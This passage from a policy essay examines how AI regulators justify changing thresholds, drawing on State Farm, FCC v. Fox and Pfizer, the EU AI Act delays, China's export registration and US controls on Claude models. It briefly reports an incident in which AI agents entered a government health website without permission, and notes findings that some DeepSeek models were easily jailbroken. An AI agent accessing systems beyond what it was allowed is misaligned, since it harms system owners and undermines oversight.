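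Registration does not seem to have delayed the first companies. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. A state outlet has reason to report that the system works smoothly. Other exporters may find it harder to tell whether they are covered. ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as well as those with 2 trillion parameters and those in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but four had passed 2 trillion parameters. The draft does not specify whose rankings decide the top ten.

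### What courts ask when a regulator changes its mind

#### Seat belts and swear words

Most American agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The leading case on reversals is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the order. It said it could no longer be sure the rule would improve safety, because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars and owners could easily detach the belts.

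The Court ruled against the agency. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags alone, because its doubts concerned only the belts. A majority also found that it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An agency may act under uncertainty, but it can't justify a decision just by stating that the evidence is uncertain. It has to examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice, whether it is making a rule or withdrawing one.

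*FCC v. Fox* (2009) gave agencies more freedom to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

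The Court also did not require evidence that nobody could obtain, since researchers would not deliberately expose children to obscene broadcasts to measure the harm. A regulator could make the same argument about testing AI assistance with real pathogens, but not about harmless laboratory trials, because researchers have already run one.

#### How little of this reaches AI thresholds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public consultation and its grounds for judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. A judge could therefore decide whether using Claude Fable 5 over the internet counts as an export, but could not overturn the controls merely because the Commerce Department explained them badly.

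The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president either, so President Trump didn't have to give a court his reasons for revoking Biden's executive order and its 10²⁶ threshold. State legislatures can also change the thresholds in their own laws without the kind of reasoning that *State Farm* requires. The two cases would matter much more if Congress gave a civilian agency power to set thresholds and did not exempt its decisions from court review.

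#### Precaution in European law

EU institutions must state the reasons for every legal act they adopt. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows what this means when the science is uncertain. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, out of concern that resistant bacteria could spread to people. An EU scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost.

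The court held that the EU may act before anyone has fully established whether a risk is real or how serious it is. But it can't rely on conjecture or demand zero risk, and it needs the most thorough scientific assessment the circumstances allow. If it departs from its scientific advisers' opinion, it must explain why, with reasoning at a scientific level at least equal to theirs.

*Pfizer* makes it easier to defend a stricter AI threshold when the evidence is real but incomplete. It is less helpful to a regulator that wants to loosen one. If uncertainty about a model's dangers justified the original threshold, the regulator has to explain what has since reduced the uncertainty or the danger.

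### The reasons regulators give

| Reason | Recent use | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Australia's plans after OpenAI agents entered a government health website | An incident or test result that the old rule would not have dealt with |
| Outdated proxy | Calls to revise the EU's 10²⁵ | A comparison of models just above and just below the line |
| Burden on industry | The rescission of the diffusion rule | The cost of complying, and what the duties achieved |
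| Competitiveness | The shorter window for government access in the US order of June 2026 | A forecast of business lost to rivals outside the rule |
| Unready standards | The EU's delay of its high-risk duties | A list of what is missing and when it will be ready |
| National security | China's draft list and the US controls on Claude models | An account of the threat and of how the rule reduces it |

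New evidence is the easiest of these justifications to check. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and released 18 recommendations from a review of the health website incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) expects the review to shape the new duty to report incidents. The government has not decided which companies the law will cover. An incident of this kind is little help with that decision, because it shows that agents can get into systems without permission but not how much training compute or what test score should bring a developer under the law.

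Complaints about burden and competitiveness may be good reasons to make a duty easier to comply with, for instance by accepting one report in several jurisdictions, but they are much weaker reasons for deciding that a model no longer counts as dangerous, because they don't bear on the model's risks. BIS didn't separate a rule's burden from a model's danger when it rescinded the diffusion rule. It objected that the requirements were burdensome and that the rule had offended dozens of countries by placing them in a lower tier. The tiers mattered mainly for chips, and BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights. A court applying *State Farm* would probably have asked why BIS hadn't considered keeping that control, as the justices in that case asked about airbags.

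A national security justification is hard to check because officials can keep the evidence secret, but outsiders can still ask whether the stated threat fits the rule. China's ministry justified its AI additions mainly by the danger of programs that write malicious code. Those programs have their own entry on the list, so the example does little to explain why the entry for frontier models should require a licence for a model with 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk thinks the frontier-model entry is mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

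The ministry also called the revision routine and promised to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. Ryan Etzcorn, an adviser quoted by The Straits Times, thought it was more than "routine maintenance". An earlier revision in 2020 added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

#### An outdated proxy can move either way

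People who call a compute threshold outdated often disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raises concerns about new models that are just as powerful but need less compute, and says algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months.

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, it would have increased to about 4.8 times its 2023 level in the three years since. A developer could now reach the ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 with about 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of ability, the Commission should lower it to roughly that figure.

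Over the same three years, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, or 64-fold. A threshold meant to cover only the models closest to the frontier should therefore rise to about 6.4 × 10²⁶. The two answers differ by a factor of about 300, although both start from the same threshold and cover the same period of technical progress. A regulator has to state the threshold's purpose before it can judge whether the number is outdated.

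*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a consultation response in the German parliament's lobby register, favors assessing capabilities directly but accepts that a compute threshold could provide legal certainty in the near term. That certainty is useful only if the threshold stays fixed for a while, which is a reason to revise it at announced intervals.

### When the standards are not ready

The EU's largest revision so far concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which are defined by their use, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. The rules for these systems are separate from those for frontier models. According to the European Commission, developers of high-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, which were to apply from August 2026 or August 2027.

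In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. Parliament approved an agreed text on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A hiring system that was high-risk before the change is still high-risk, but its developer gets 16 more months before the duties apply.

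*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a collection of the legislature's explanations, gives the official reason for the delay. Technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess and supervise the systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards translate a general requirement, such as adequate robustness, into something a company can build and an assessor can check. Without them, two careful companies could spend heavily on different solutions and both be wrong. This is a reasonable ground for delay, and it doesn't depend on the systems having become safer.

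Public authorities caused the delay, though, not the companies or the people affected by their systems. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and member states were struggling to appoint enforcers, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. A regulator that can postpone a duty because it is unprepared gets some benefit from its own lateness. The legislature maintained that the changes would not reduce protection, but someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will have less protection than the original timetable promised.

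The Commission also faced pressure unrelated to standards. The Express Tribune reported that the Trump administration had pushed the EU to soften its technology rules and that the president had threatened tariffs on countries whose rules harmed American technology. The official reason could still be true, since the standards were late, but the threats make it harder to know whether the Commission would have chosen the same delay without them.

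Under the original proposal, the duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were available, and no later than a final deadline. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*, reported that governments found the criteria unclear and the timing unpredictable, and that some asked what would happen if the standards and guidance still weren't ready. The final law has fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but if the standards are late again, the Commission can use the same argument for another delay.

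The same law changed other rules for different reasons. Legislators banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, citing the spread of such systems since the original Act. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which they thought was unclear and too broad, so that software intended only for convenience or efficiency won't make a product high-risk.

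For frontier models, it would be dangerous to let regulators delay a threshold without a time limit because standards are not ready. No accepted test measures how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a regulator that waited for one might not apply a capability threshold for years.

### What it would take to raise 10²⁵ to 10²⁶

Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold so that it reflects the state of the art, but does not list easing that burden as a ground for an amendment. The Commission would have to make a technical case, because a delegated act that cited only the cost to European firms would be open to challenge.

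A justification for changing the threshold would need to begin with the threshold's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition supports a threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve, and it is the best argument for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

Next, the Commission would have to show that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ no longer belong in that group. It could run the same tests on a sample of models from each side of 10²⁶, with equally good harnesses, and publish the results. This would be hardest to show for Chinese models. The largest one released by 20 October 2026 had used about 2 × 10²⁵, yet The Straits Times reports that models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made significant progress that summer in catching up with the American leaders. If any of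 them matched the most advanced models on the relevant tests, the new threshold would miss a model that the Act's definition covers.

A model trained with less compute may be easier to misuse than one trained with more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below California's threshold, although a US government testing centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks than similar American models. Those DeepSeek models are now old, but the Commission would need newer test results before treating lower compute as a sign of lower risk.

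The Commission would then have to explain how it would find any dangerous models among those it releases from the rules. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 84 models would fall outside the rules by the end of 2028, roughly half of those above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still designate any of them individually, but officials would have to identify the dangerous ones themselves instead of relying on developers to come forward.

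The Commission should also consider smaller changes, even though no European court applies *State Farm*. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported updating the threshold together with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets developers argue against classification, so the Commission could make that procedure faster and more predictable before changing the threshold. It could also choose a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶, which would still cover models whose training compute falls between the two.

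Article 51 does not require the Commission to consult the EU's panel of independent scientists, but if the panel advised against the change, *Pfizer* suggests that the Commission would have to give a reply of comparable scientific quality. On the public evidence, the forecast growth in the number of models is a fair argument for some increase, but the Chinese models make a tenfold increase hard to justify.

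Courts might never review a tenfold increase in the threshold. Member states, Parliament and the Council could challenge it, but an ordinary citizen or a safety group would struggle to show the direct personal effect that EU courts require. A developer newly covered by a lower threshold would have a reason to sue and a much better chance of getting a hearing. Courts are therefore more likely to examine a decision that lowers the threshold than one that raises it.

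### Asking the same questions about June 2026

On 30 June 2026 the Commerce Department openly withdrew its controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which would satisfy the first requirement in *Fox*. It also gave a reason related to danger, which was that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and the department had reassessed the risk. The department had also considered an option short of full withdrawal, as its partial release of Mythos 5 four days earlier shows.

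The department's explanation falls short on evidence, since it published no test of the new safeguards. A court applying *State Farm* would ask how the data supported the decision, but the exemption for export controls prevents any court from doing so.

The brevity of the original letter also made the reversal easier. Under *Fox*, an agency must explain a change more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. The letter of 12 June contained no detailed findings, so the department had none to contradict when it reversed the decision 18 days later. Explaining a first decision carefully gives critics material to use against a later one, and export control law gives agencies no incentive to do it.

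### Proposals for better revision

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to address this dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used in preparing the law.

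This should help California decide whether its duties are too light. If incident reports showed the same failure at several large developers, the legislature would have grounds to require a specific safeguard. It will help less in deciding where to set the threshold. Developers below 10²⁶ operations file no reports under the law, so the Department of Technology will learn very little about models that perhaps should be covered. The department could fill part of this gap by testing a few leading models below the threshold each year, especially open-weight ones that anyone can download. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, which such tests would need.

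Regulators can also make less depend on the threshold. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state can take its time correcting a threshold that triggers only transparency requirements, but that would be unwise if the threshold determined whether a dangerous model may be released.

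China's interim registration offers a way to collect information about models before deciding which need a licence. A government could ask developers for their training compute and test results for a year, then place the threshold where the data show a real difference. It would have to define the temporary duty more clearly than Announcement 48 does. In late November, Akin still described the range of technologies and activities covered as unsettled, and a company that doesn't know whether it has to register may supply poor data or none.

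Australia intends to require companies to respond to updated standards as technology changes. The legislature could then avoid amending the law for every new test, but whoever writes the standards would make the important decisions. The standards writers would need to give reasons and consult outsiders, as a regulator does. Otherwise, the flexibility would mostly benefit the companies with the best access to them.

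Regulators could make any of these systems easier to check by recording, when they set a threshold, its purpose and the facts they are relying on. The Commission could state that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to cover the models closest to the frontier, list the test results that support this, and promise to review the threshold if a model below it matched the leading models or if half the models above it fell well behind them. Anyone proposing to raise the threshold later would have to address those facts. If the real reason was the cost to French and German companies, the Commission would have to say so and ask the legislature to change the law.
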